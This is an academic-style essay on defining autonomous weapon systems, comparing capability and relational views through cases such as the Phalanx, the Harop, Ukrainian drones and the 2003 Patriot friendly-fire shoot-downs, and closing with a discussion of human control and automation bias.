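The many attempts to find one correct definition may be mistaken. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft dated 3 November, Lundgren and Wood (2026) compare the problem to defining a yellow Labrador. A geneticist may need the dog's taxonomy and the genes behind its coat, while a hunter may need to know only that it fetches birds. Lundgren and Wood judge a definition mainly by how useful it is for a given purpose, because engineers keep changing what weapons can do.

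They still want everyone to start from one *base definition*, and they set six criteria for it:

1. It is as accurate as possible.
2. It is broadly useful.
3. Scientists and non-scientists can both accept it.
4. It is non-prejudicial, so it doesn't settle later arguments in advance.
5. It is time-neutral: nobody has designed it to make sure that the weapons do, or don't, already exist.
6. It is use-neutral, and so not tied to particular tasks or targets.

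The British definition of 2017 fails the fifth.

Lundgren and Wood's base definition keeps the capability view but corrects two problems with it. Read literally, the Pentagon's wording could cover animals, such as combat dogs or the bats that American researchers hoped to load with incendiaries in the Second World War, and even soldiers, if an army counts as one large system. It might also exclude a weapon that can't attack because it is temporarily broken. Lundgren and Wood therefore define autonomous weapon systems as machine-based weapon systems that, if they are working properly and someone has activated them, can "identify, select, and engage targets without contemporaneous human input". The word "contemporaneous" makes clear that earlier programming doesn't count as input.

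They consider this suitable only for the most general rules. For anything else, users add *modules*, which are further terms that narrow the class. The paper offers ten groups of them and says that others are possible:

| Module | What the user specifies | The imagined drone |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and learning | The level of autonomy, and whether the system can rewrite its own rules | Fixed rules |
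| Functions | Which steps it does alone: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess | All except assessing the result, in setting 3 |
| Lethality | Whether its design is meant to kill | Yes, if the vehicles have crews |
| Target class | People or objects | Objects, with the vehicle file loaded |
| Movement and role | Mobile or fixed, offensive or defensive | Mobile, mainly offensive |
| Swarming | Whether it acts as part of a swarm | No |
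| Type of force | Kinetic or explosive, or neither | Explosive |
| Electronic warfare | Whether it interferes with signals | No |
| Cyber | Whether it attacks software or networks | No |
| Information and cognitive warfare | Whether it works on people's beliefs or resolve | No |

The lethality module reflects the complaint that, under paragraph 25, even an interceptor that targets only incoming missiles is "capable of" causing deaths, because debris may fall on a town. Lundgren and Wood would reserve "lethal" for systems designed to be lethal, which is close to the design test that the expert group declined to adopt.

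The first module has the same problem as the engineers' scales. The paper's template, "with autonomy of level *n*" in functions *x*, *y* and *z*, uses a single *n* for all three functions. A drafter can avoid this by grading each function separately.

### A definition for one rule

Suppose that an army wants a rule on where its units may launch weapons that nobody can call off. Lundgren and Wood advise starting from the use, which here makes several modules irrelevant. The rule should apply whether or not the drone learns, so the drafter leaves out learning. Swarming and cyber capabilities don't matter either. The functions, the target class, the mobility and the explosive force all do, because they affect who might be near the strike. A first attempt might be:

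*A roaming anti-vehicle weapon is a mobile, machine-based weapon system with an explosive payload that, if properly functioning, can find, track, select and engage vehicles after activation without contemporaneous human input.*

This covers the drone in both setting 2 and setting 3, since in each it can fire without human action. But the army was concerned that nobody can stop the weapon, and none of the ten modules expresses that. The drafter has to add one for the operator's role: *and that no person can stop between launch and impact*. With this addition, the definition covers the drone only in setting 3.

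### The case against the demanding view

Lundgren and Wood treat Taddeo and Blanchard's definition as the best-developed example of a "demanding view", which adds requirements to the capability view. They object to nearly every phrase in the definition.

They mainly object that the definition is not neutral. They argue that a weapon that rewrites its own rules in the field would be unlawful, because lawyers could not establish during an Article 36 review what it would do, and commanders could not be sure of directing it at a military objective or limiting its effects. If all autonomous weapons were like that by definition, a ban would follow automatically.

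The best reply is that the definition only requires a weapon to change its internal states, which a guided missile does whenever its seeker goes from searching to homing, and says that it "may also" be able to change its rules. Lundgren and Wood extend the charge to changes of state, which would make most guided missiles illegal. Their stronger point is that Taddeo and Blanchard, in their later papers, rely on learning when they criticise autonomous weapons. Even then, it isn't certain that a weapon that learns must be unlawful. The Lords committee asked for thresholds at which a weapon that keeps learning would need a new review, so it assumed that lawyers can review such a weapon.

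Taddeo and Blanchard use "agent" in "artificial agent" as computer scientists do, to mean a system that takes in information and acts on it to reach a goal. They describe its internal states in terms such as the weights of a neural network. Two objections to the phrase rest on Lundgren and Wood's definition of an agent as someone who makes genuine choices and can answer for them. By that definition, no present machine qualifies, while a human clone might qualify as an agent that people made artificially. Neither objection applies to Taddeo and Blanchard's meaning, but "machine-based system" is still the safer phrase for a treaty, because most of its readers are not computer scientists.

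Lundgren and Wood also find "kinetic force" and "physical entity" too narrow, because modern armies jam signals and attack networks, and a jammer that covers a whole area isn't aimed at any particular object. Taddeo and Blanchard can answer that the restriction excludes a chatbot that picks foreign users and sends them propaganda. Lundgren and Wood fault the Pentagon's wording for including that chatbot. The right scope depends on whether the definition is needed for rules about killing or for a survey of automated warfare, so the objection supports Lundgren and Wood's case for several definitions better than it refutes Taddeo and Blanchard's definition.

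The remaining criticisms are easier to answer. If a weapon must be "deployed with the purpose of" using force, an armed drone sent only to observe would not count during that flight, unless "purpose" means what the army keeps the drone for. "Able to" need not exclude a broken weapon, since people say that a car can do 150 kilometres an hour even when its battery is flat. Adding "if properly functioning" would make this explicit. The definition is also well over a hundred words long, but modular definitions grow too, and the army's already needs more than forty words.

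This dispute reflects a disagreement about method. Lundgren and Wood test the definition mainly by whether it covers what most participants in the debate call autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard wanted to change how people use the term, because they thought the American and Red Cross definitions overlooked adaptation. Departing from common usage may make their proposal inconvenient, but does not by itself make it wrong.

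### The operator as a module

Lundgren and Wood accept much of the relational view. They follow Scharre and Horowitz in speaking of autonomous functions rather than autonomous vehicles, and they quote the engineer Antsaklis's point that a system is always autonomous with respect to certain goals. Their framework can accommodate the rest of the relational view by adding a module for the operator, as in the army's definition.

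The base definition already includes the relation between operator and weapon, as the Pentagon's definition did. Under the words "without contemporaneous human input", the operator's role helps determine whether a weapon is autonomous, whereas swarming or explosive force only narrows the class. A module on the operator adds detail about who could have intervened, how long before the strike they last acted, and whether they could still stop it.

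A supporter of the relational view could accept the framework if any rule about human control had to include that module. Lundgren and Wood let the drafter decide whether to include it. Without the module, the definition covers a clearly defined class of machines but doesn't distinguish setting 2 from setting 3.

### When every user has a definition

*Meaningful Human Command* is one of several recent works to observe that the field still lacks an agreed test: *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds no universally accepted standard for deciding whether a given object is a fully autonomous weapon system. The definitions that Taddeo and Blanchard collected show what that costs. Here is how five of them apply to the imagined drone in setting 3, with fixed targeting rules:

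| Definition | Condition that decides the case | Is the drone autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 | Can select and engage targets after activation | Yes |
| Netherlands, 2017 | Nobody can stop the attack after launch | Yes |
| Norway, 2017 (provisional) | Not confined within tight limits of space and time | Depends on the area and the length of the flight |
| China, 2018 | Learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No |
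| Britain, 2018 | Understands higher-level intent | No |

If the last four governments had all promised never to use autonomous weapons, the Dutch would have had to give up setting 3, Norway would have had to limit the flights, and China and Britain could still have used the drone freely. Taddeo and Blanchard similarly argue that, although 30 states had reportedly endorsed a ban by August 2020, it is hard to identify the weapons to be banned, let alone enforce the ban, without a shared definition.

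Differing definitions also hamper research. A count of autonomous weapons in service under the American definition can't be compared with a count under the Chinese definition, and a finding about accidents among weapons that meet one definition may not hold for weapons that meet the other.

Lundgren and Wood offer a partial remedy in which everyone starts from the same base and lists the modules they add, so readers can see where two definitions differ. They also want the people concerned to draft definitions together and to be open about their political aims. Researchers could do this now, but a government that benefits from a narrow definition has little reason to be so open. It could add "able to learn" to the base and still call the result "autonomous weapons".

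Keeping the plain name for the base class and giving every narrower class a longer name would make that harder. A government that promised not to build "self-learning autonomous weapons" would then visibly be promising less than one that renounced all autonomous weapons.

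## Whether one weapon can move in and out of the category

A government that renounced all autonomous weapons would still have to decide what to do about weapons whose autonomy can be switched on and off. On the relational view, the imagined drone becomes autonomous in selecting targets when its operator changes the setting, and stops being autonomous in that task when she changes it back. On the capability view, the drone is classified by its most autonomous setting, whether or not that setting is in use.

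The Pentagon mostly takes the second position. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons, "including weapon systems with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation". A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended" to function autonomously, which again raises the question of whose intention counts.

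### The modes of a ship's gun

The Phalanx, which defends US Navy ships at close range, has two main modes, manual and automatic. The crew runs it remotely from a control panel. In both modes, the gun's own radar searches for approaching objects and its computer assesses each one. According to Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, who surveyed existing weapons for SIPRI in 2017, the computer checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it keeps to its predicted path, and whether its speed falls between two limits, which the crew can adjust. If several objects pass all three checks, guns of this kind generally prioritize the most imminent threat.

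In manual mode, the computer recommends firing and the operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer fires and then assesses whether it has destroyed the target, though the operator can manually override it to break off the engagement. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close In Weapon System* (2024), a supplier's brochure, advertises "completely autonomous" performance of every step from searching to assessing the kill. That describes the automatic mode. In manual mode, a person decides whether the same gun fires, although the machine has already done nearly all the work leading up to that decision.

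Classifying the Phalanx by how it is used requires knowing which mode is normal. Horowitz thinks that people usually control the gun directly. But Boulanin and Verbruggen think that crews probably leave close-in guns in general to fire under supervision, because these guns are the last line of defence, though they admit that public information is scarce.

### The modes of a loitering munition

A loitering munition circles over an area while it seeks a target, then dives into it. The Harpy, described earlier, has only one way of working, which is to hunt radars without an operator. Its successor, the Harop, has two. In the first it works much as the Harpy does:

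1. Before launch, people fix the area in which it may attack.
2. It flies there by satellite navigation or along a pre-programmed route.
3. On arrival it switches on a seeker that detects radars.
4. It searches for a radar and attacks it.

Some weapons in this family can also rank their targets. The Harpy NG, another successor, can carry several pre-programmed scenarios. If it doesn't find its primary target, it moves on to a secondary one.

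The Harop's second mode is for valuable targets such as armoured vehicles. In this mode, the weapon uses optical and infrared sensors to find and follow types of target that people have defined beforehand. An operator watches and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. After aborting, the operator can order the weapon to resume circling, destroy itself or, in some cases, fly home.

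Boulanin and Verbruggen call this second mode "human-in-the-loop". But an operator who supervises and can abort is on the loop, unless the Harop also waits for her approval before it dives. They describe no such step. The table covers both possibilities.

| Step | Phalanx, manual | Phalanx, automatic | Harop, supervised | Harop, hunting radars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Crew | Crew | People, by target type | People, by area and target type |
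| Finding an object | Gun's radar | Gun's radar | Optical and infrared sensors | Radar-detecting seeker |
| Judging it to be a target | Computer | Computer | Computer, with the operator watching | Computer |
| Starting the attack | Operator | Computer | Operator, or computer unless she aborts | Computer |

Switching the Phalanx to automatic mode gives the machine the decision to fire. Switching the Harop to its autonomous mode also changes what it looks for and which sensor it uses. It can attack a radar without an operator, but that doesn't mean it can do the same to a tank, which gives off no comparable signal. A rule that classifies a weapon by its most autonomous mode must therefore also specify the target. Lundgren and Wood, who defend a version of the capability view, accept that a system's level of autonomy may differ between functions. Judging by the Harop, they should also accept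 that it may differ between targets.

### What SIPRI counted in 2017

The largest public survey of these weapons counted them by what they could do. Boulanin and Verbruggen used open sources to build a dataset of military systems with autonomous functions from twelve countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. For each system they recorded its type, purpose, users, stage of development and autonomous capabilities. By April 2017 the dataset, which they did not claim was complete, contained 381 systems, of which 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear.

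Moving around was the most common autonomous function. Of the 336 systems that could move, 277 could direct some of their own motion, though most of those that navigated by themselves merely followed a list of coordinates that a person had typed in. Targeting came second, with 154 systems, and intelligence third, with 56. The 154 divide as follows:

| What the targeting software does | Systems |
|---|---|
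| Advises an operator, who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Can attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Advises an operator, but may also be able to attack alone | 31 |
| Finds targets for others, on systems that are unarmed (23) or of unknown status (1) | 24 |

On the capability view, the dataset held at least 49 autonomous weapons and perhaps as many as 80. Most of the 49 were defences against incoming projectiles. These defences generally had several modes, and crews used the autonomous one only when people would have been too slow. On the relational view, we can't say how many of the 49 were autonomous without knowing which modes the crews were using. The number might be close to zero on a quiet day and close to 49 during a missile attack.

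The two views lead to the same conclusion about weapons with a single mode. Only four loitering weapons in operation, all Israeli, could find and attack targets entirely by themselves: the Harpy, the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K. Of these, only the Harpy had no supervised mode, so whoever launches one is always out of the loop.

These figures are out of date because the dataset predates most of the drones that Russia and Ukraine have used since 2022, and it was a count of complete systems made when upgrades came less often.

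### Drones in Ukraine

Most drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to a person who flies them, finds the target and attacks it. Jamming, distance or hills can cut that link. Armies have responded by giving the software some of the pilot's tasks. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that automatic target recognition and navigation aids were routine in Ukraine by June 2026.

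People still perform most of the tasks in a drone attack. According to CSIS, it typically takes three to six people to hit one target with one first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera. Besides the pilot, the team includes someone who watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. A navigation aid takes over one of the pilot's tasks, but the commander still makes that decision.

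On the relational view, each such upgrade moves a task from a person to the machine, and the change is gradual. On the capability view, the drone stays outside the category until an upgrade gives it the last of the critical functions.

Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strikes of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, falls near that line. As Tan describes the strikes, operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens. If a drone then lost its signal, it could correct its course, identify and rank targets with its onboard camera software, and detonate on impact. This looks like an ordinary guided attack because an operator chose the group, but software that can rank aircraft within a chosen group can perhaps also do so across an airfield without an operator's choice. If so, the drone could already select targets without an operator, and people chose the target groups only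 because the Ukrainians used it that way.

Russia's V2U drone may be further along. Tan writes that Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and that it can reportedly choose and attack targets with no operator involved. CSIS is inconsistent, calling the V2U "fully autonomous" but also saying that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything by itself and that Russia is the closest. Experts disagree about this drone even though Russia has used it since February 2025, so what a weapon can do is not always easier to establish than how it is used.

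Manufacturers' descriptions don't settle whether a weapon is autonomous, because makers have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate its autonomy. General Dynamics advertises complete autonomy for a gun that shoots at missiles. STM, the Turkish company that makes the Kargu-2, says a human operator carries out the weapon's strike missions in full, and disputes that it acted autonomously in Libya.

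Policy can also give a weapon less autonomy than it is technically capable of. Tan's example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can run a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each attack, which puts the operator "in the loop". Tan concludes that whether a weapon is autonomous depends partly on whether people choose to let it act alone.

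This conclusion is right about any particular attack, but it depends on what stops the Altius from attacking without consent. Tan attributes this to both the system's design and its operating procedure. If the software can't attack without consent, the Altius resembles the locked drone discussed earlier. If only a rule in the manual prevents it, a tired or desperate unit could break that rule in seconds, and it seems strange to say that the weapon lacked the capability until then.

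### The armed drone sent to observe

Lundgren and Wood object that, under Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, armed drones would stop being autonomous weapons whenever an army sent them only to observe. If the drones then found the enemy and the people overseeing them switched them to a mode that allows strikes, the same drones, with the same missiles, would become autonomous weapons again in mid-air. Lundgren and Wood think this is plainly wrong, because a deployment's purpose should not change what a thing essentially is. Their objection also counts against classifying weapons by use.

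The example needs some adjustment before it applies to the relational view, which is about who does which task, not what the commander intends. During the observation flight, the drone searches and navigates by itself, but nobody has given it the choice of what to attack. At the switch, someone gives it that choice too. This changes the division of tasks, and whoever investigates the strike will want to know who made the change and when.

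The noun "autonomous weapon" can make it seem odd that one weapon could move in and out of the category. "The drone is now choosing targets without its operator" can be false at eleven and true at noon, and nobody finds this odd. But "The drone is an autonomous weapon" sounds like a statement about what kind of thing the drone is, and we don't expect that to change during a flight. Similarly, we still call someone a bus driver when she is on holiday and not driving.

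Lundgren and Wood themselves provide the best solution. They imagine an insurgent who tampers with a self-driving car's crash-avoidance system and sends the car into the gates of a military base. They would say that it is an autonomous car *being used as* an autonomous weapon, though they allow that there may be good arguments on both sides. A defender of the relational view can apply the same distinction in reverse and say that the armed drone on its observation flight is an autonomous weapon being used as a camera. Buyers and inspectors can then use "is" to describe what the army owns, while investigators use "is being used as" to describe what people and machines did on a given day.

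The reply works, but it gives up part of the relational view, because it admits a stable category that includes the drone even when the drone isn't choosing targets. Someone could avoid this by insisting that "autonomous weapon" only ever describes a use, but this would bring back the easy evasion that the capability view was meant to prevent.

### When the target moves

A weapon's relation to its operator can also change without anyone touching a switch. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, US deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, describes the Pentagon's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own target after activation.

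His own examples show how one flight can cross that line. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile entered service in the early 1980s and was never used in combat. A ship's crew would fire it at an enemy ship whose direction and rough distance they knew. If the missile reached the end of its run without detecting a target, it began a radar search of all the water the enemy ship could have reached since launch. That area is π(*vt*)², where *v* is the enemy ship's top speed and *t* is the time since launch, so it grows with the square of the time. For a ship that can make 30 knots, it is about 177 square nautical miles after 15 minutes and about 707 after 30.

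The missile starts out looking for the ship that the crew chose, but by the end it may be looking for any ship in a large area of sea. Work lists it among autonomous weapons because it could search, and it would count as autonomous under the capability view for the same reason. That label is sensible for a navy deciding whether to buy the missile. But a captain deciding whether to fire needs to distinguish a shot at a nearby ship from one that ends in a search of 700 square miles, and the label is the same for both.

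Tan describes a similar problem on land. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan thinks the Pentagon's definitions leave it unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it does, the commander approved an attack on a group, but the drones are choosing individual targets from whatever tanks they come across.

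These cases favour the relational view, because the link between a person's choice and the object hit is what changes. They also show the view's limits, because "that ship" doesn't turn into "any ship" at a particular minute, so anyone who wants a rule has to pick a somewhat arbitrary time or area. The US military faced this choice with LOCAAS, a loitering weapon designed to find missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles and search 62 square miles, or search a larger area if the target was closer. Work reports that defence leaders never fielded it because they feared it would hit the wrong things, especially as the area or duration of the search increased.

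### Capable in which surroundings?

The capability view ignores use, but it still faces this problem because a weapon's capability also depends on where it is. The conditions *c* in the four-place formula include both the mode, *m*, and the surroundings, *e*. The operator can choose the mode from a menu, but she can't choose the weather, and the enemy usually influences the terrain.

When we claim that a weapon can attack without its operator, we must also specify the surroundings *e* in which A(*x*, *o*, *T*, (*m*, *e*)) holds for some available mode *m*. For example, a drone might recognise tanks reliably in open desert but find nothing in woodland, where the army buying it expects to fight.

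| Surroundings that count | Is the drone autonomous? |
|---|---|
| Any surroundings in which it works | Yes |
| All surroundings | No |
| The surroundings in which the army plans to use it | No |

The second reading would leave the category empty, because no weapon works everywhere. The third makes membership depend on use again, through the army's plans. The first is defensible, because a weapon can have a capability that works only in some surroundings, just as sugar is soluble although it won't dissolve in oil. An exact capability definition should name those surroundings, as a chemist would name the solvent.

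Real target recognition software fails less neatly than this. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a 2011 review which found that the software worked reliably in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections rose significantly as the weather worsened or the background became cluttered. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so those results don't establish today's limits, but they do show that it can fail in more than one way. In a wood, a drone might overlook every tank and attack nothing, or it might mistake a tractor for a tank and attack it. In the second case the drone still selects and engages a target without its operator, so it is just as autonomous as it was in the desert, and more dangerous. False detections therefore aren't evidence that a weapon leaves the category when it enters a wood.

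In other cases the surroundings do remove the ability altogether. Some tanks carry active protection systems, which have to detect and shoot down an incoming rocket too fast for a crew to approve each shot. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, ten metres is enough. The Drozd, the first such system in operation, covered only the 60 degrees in front of the turret, so the crew had to turn the turret to protect another side.

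A Drozd in perfect order would not have responded to a rocket from behind. Lundgren and Wood's phrase "if properly functioning" keeps a broken weapon in the category, but it doesn't help here because nothing is broken. The natural answer is that the Drozd could attack by itself *in some directions*, which is the first reading in the table. Capability writers can give that answer, but they then have to accept that "autonomous weapon" is a very thin description, which applies to a system that protects a tank from the front whether or not it also protects the back.

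### Capable in which version?

It is also hard to decide what counts as one weapon. The name "Phalanx" covers several generations of the same gun, as well as related systems. A later configuration, Block 1B, added a mode for surface targets such as small fast boats. NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for ships and their weapons, describes a land-based version that defends against rockets, artillery and mortars. It also describes SeaRAM, which combines the Phalanx's sensors with a missile launcher, and the use of the Phalanx as a platform for lasers.

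SeaRAM has the Phalanx's sensors but not its gun, so it is debatable whether it counts as a Phalanx. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the land-based Phalanx can engage only incoming projectiles, while the ship's version can also engage boats. They attribute the difference mainly to the greater danger of hitting the wrong thing on land. If they are right, where an army meant to use the gun shaped what it could do.

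With drones the changes are faster and harder to see. An engineer can replace a drone's target-recognition program without changing its airframe, serial number or name. An inspector's finding that the drone cannot select targets alone may be out of date a month later. CSIS reports that a White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive and review it every year, so that it keeps pace with what AI systems can do.

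Under the 2023 directive, a modified weapon needs fresh approval from senior officials if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved before. Only the algorithms are part of the machine, while the other four concern where, why and against whom people will use it. Two weapons with identical hardware can therefore count as different for the purpose of approval.

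CSIS argues that software which selects targets and sends drones against them should itself count as an autonomous weapon system, whether or not it runs on the drone. That would include a command program that assigns targets to a hundred simple drones. A simple drone could then become part of an autonomous weapon when it connects to the program and stop being part of one when it disconnects. This definition is based on capability, but it would still let a drone move in and out of the category, which Lundgren and Wood find odd in definitions based on use.

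### What each view has to concede

Defenders of the relational view can still claim that one machine is autonomous in one mode and not in another. But they should concede that whether the machine has a mode is a fact about the machine, and that this is often easier to establish than the mode's use. Outsiders know which modes the Phalanx has, for example, but can only guess how often crews use each.

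Defenders of the capability view can keep a stable category if they specify the targets, surroundings and version of the weapon they mean. They should also concede that membership alone doesn't determine what to do with a weapon. The Phalanx's exemption from the Pentagon's extra review, for instance, depends on how the Navy intends to use the gun. The exemption covers weapons that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision and only against materiel. It would no longer apply if the Navy wanted the same gun to fire by itself at people on a beach, even though the gun was already in the category.

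In April 2016 Azerbaijan used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh to hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. Its forces reportedly used the weapon's supervised mode. An official deciding whether to allow a sale of the Harop would need to know that it can also find and attack radars on its own. Someone investigating the bus attack would need to know who was watching the screen and whether that person could still have called off the strike.

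## Whether the human's part can be described and measured

If autonomy is a relation between a person and a machine, an investigator of the Harop strike would have to establish what that relation was during the attack, as well as who was at the screen. Some critics doubt that the usual phrases are enough to do this. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the US Army's Patriot air defence system. He writes that American missile defence units have long had to keep "positive human control" over their weapons, but nobody has clearly defined the term, and officials claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". If he is right, "on the loop" may describe a person's assigned role and not what that person does in an attack.

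### Ten seconds for one strike or for twelve

In setting 2, the imagined drone's operator has ten seconds to veto a strike. Suppose she needs four seconds to study the picture, check the map for farms and decide. With one drone, she has time to spare. Now suppose she oversees twelve drones that all propose a strike at the same moment.

| Strikes proposed at once | Seconds available for each | Checks she can finish | Strikes nobody checks |
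|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 2 | 10 |

The operator is on the loop for all twelve strikes by the usual definition, because she could have vetoed any of them. But she could not have considered more than two. A button that halted all twelve drones would let her stop the attack, but it would not help her tell the tanks from the tractors.

If the drones waited for her approval instead, the same rush would delay ten strikes rather than let them through. That protection disappears if she approves everything to clear her screen. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to the UN talks, which said that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little if any judgement over the use of force.

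Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can justifiably place in its performance. The operator handling twelve strikes at once has lost most of her direct control, but the army may still have indirect control if thorough tests show that the drone rarely mistakes a tractor for a tank. One has to test the drone to assess indirect control, but good results don't show that the operator decided anything, so assessing direct control requires studying her at work.

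### Patriot's two modes

Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, has a mode for each of the two command relationships. In semi-automatic mode, it does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s that was meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot's engineers adapted Safeguard's control logic. But Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded air where objects are much easier to mistake for one another. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, the Army's guidance to crews was not to use that mode.

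Crews began to use Patriot's automatic mode in the Gulf War of 1991, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of the defence. The Army was pleased with the results and kept relying on it, while reducing its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992. Twelve years later, a member of the team that had investigated Patriot's mistakes in Iraq told him that the paper had predicted all of them.

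### The shoot-downs of 2003

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They queried the object using "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a radio system to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and received no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

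The crew were missing three pieces of information. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have asked for a second, unencrypted reply that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

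The board found many contributory faults. Patriot's computer classified objects using criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. These criteria were much too broad for the threat from Iraq, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The rules for firing in self-defence did too little to protect friendly aircraft. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The board also criticised the planning of the aircraft's route and the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. The Patriot crew had followed their rules, but if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

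The board's list of faults includes "autonomous Patriot battery operation", which refers to the crew's isolation from their headquarters, not the computer's independence from the crew. The battery decided to fire independently of its battalion, but the crew depended heavily on the computer to identify what they were firing at. Both relations were part of the cause, so a description of the event needs to include both.

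Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which gave people time to check again. According to Hawley, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order caused them to fire. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the Patriot's seeker locked on to the jet.

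The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different account, from US Central Command, in which two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile, and their agreement made them all more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

The two accounts disagree about whether anyone decided to fire. Central Command's version has a person giving the order, while in Hawley's a person unknowingly removed the last obstacle and the computer then fired. This supports the critics, since even lengthy investigations have not produced an agreed description of the human part in one of the best-studied mistakes by an automated weapon. The Tornado case is more encouraging, because the British board did work out what the crew knew and how long they had, although it needed the flight recorder, the wreckage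 and witnesses from two countries.

### Who or what was at fault?

The Patriot units' mistakes were rare as a share of flights but common as a share of engagements. The Defense Science Board's (2005) review of Patriot's performance reports that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The two wrong engagements amount to about one per 20,000 flights. But American crews fired on only eleven occasions, so 18% of their engagements were against their own side.

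Both figures are correct. They differ because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. If a computer detected all nine missiles and wrongly flagged only one friendly flight in 10,000, it would produce about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. An operator who had heard that the computer was 99.99% accurate on friendly aircraft could easily conclude that she should believe every alarm.

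The Board blamed a largely automatic operating procedure and training that taught operators to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an earlier report for the Army Research Laboratory, traces the problems further back. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the crew without working out whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training, which was largely rote drills, did not cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

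Under the test in Hawley's report, supervision is effective only if soldiers make the final decision to fire and don't accept the computer's recommendation uncritically. He later concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". This makes a system's autonomy depend on its crew's training as well as its equipment. Two crews using identical equipment in semi-automatic mode could have different degrees of control because one has learned when to doubt the computer.

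A defender of the capability view can object that classification would be hopeless if it depended on the crew's skill, because no inspector could examine every crew. That is a good reason to leave skill out of the definition of an autonomous weapon, but not to ignore it when deciding whether a particular unit may use one.

### Experiments on machine advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject its advice when one should accept it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest study of both in a military task, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

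Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times. In each of ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave advice that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the teammate as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

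Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for those who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

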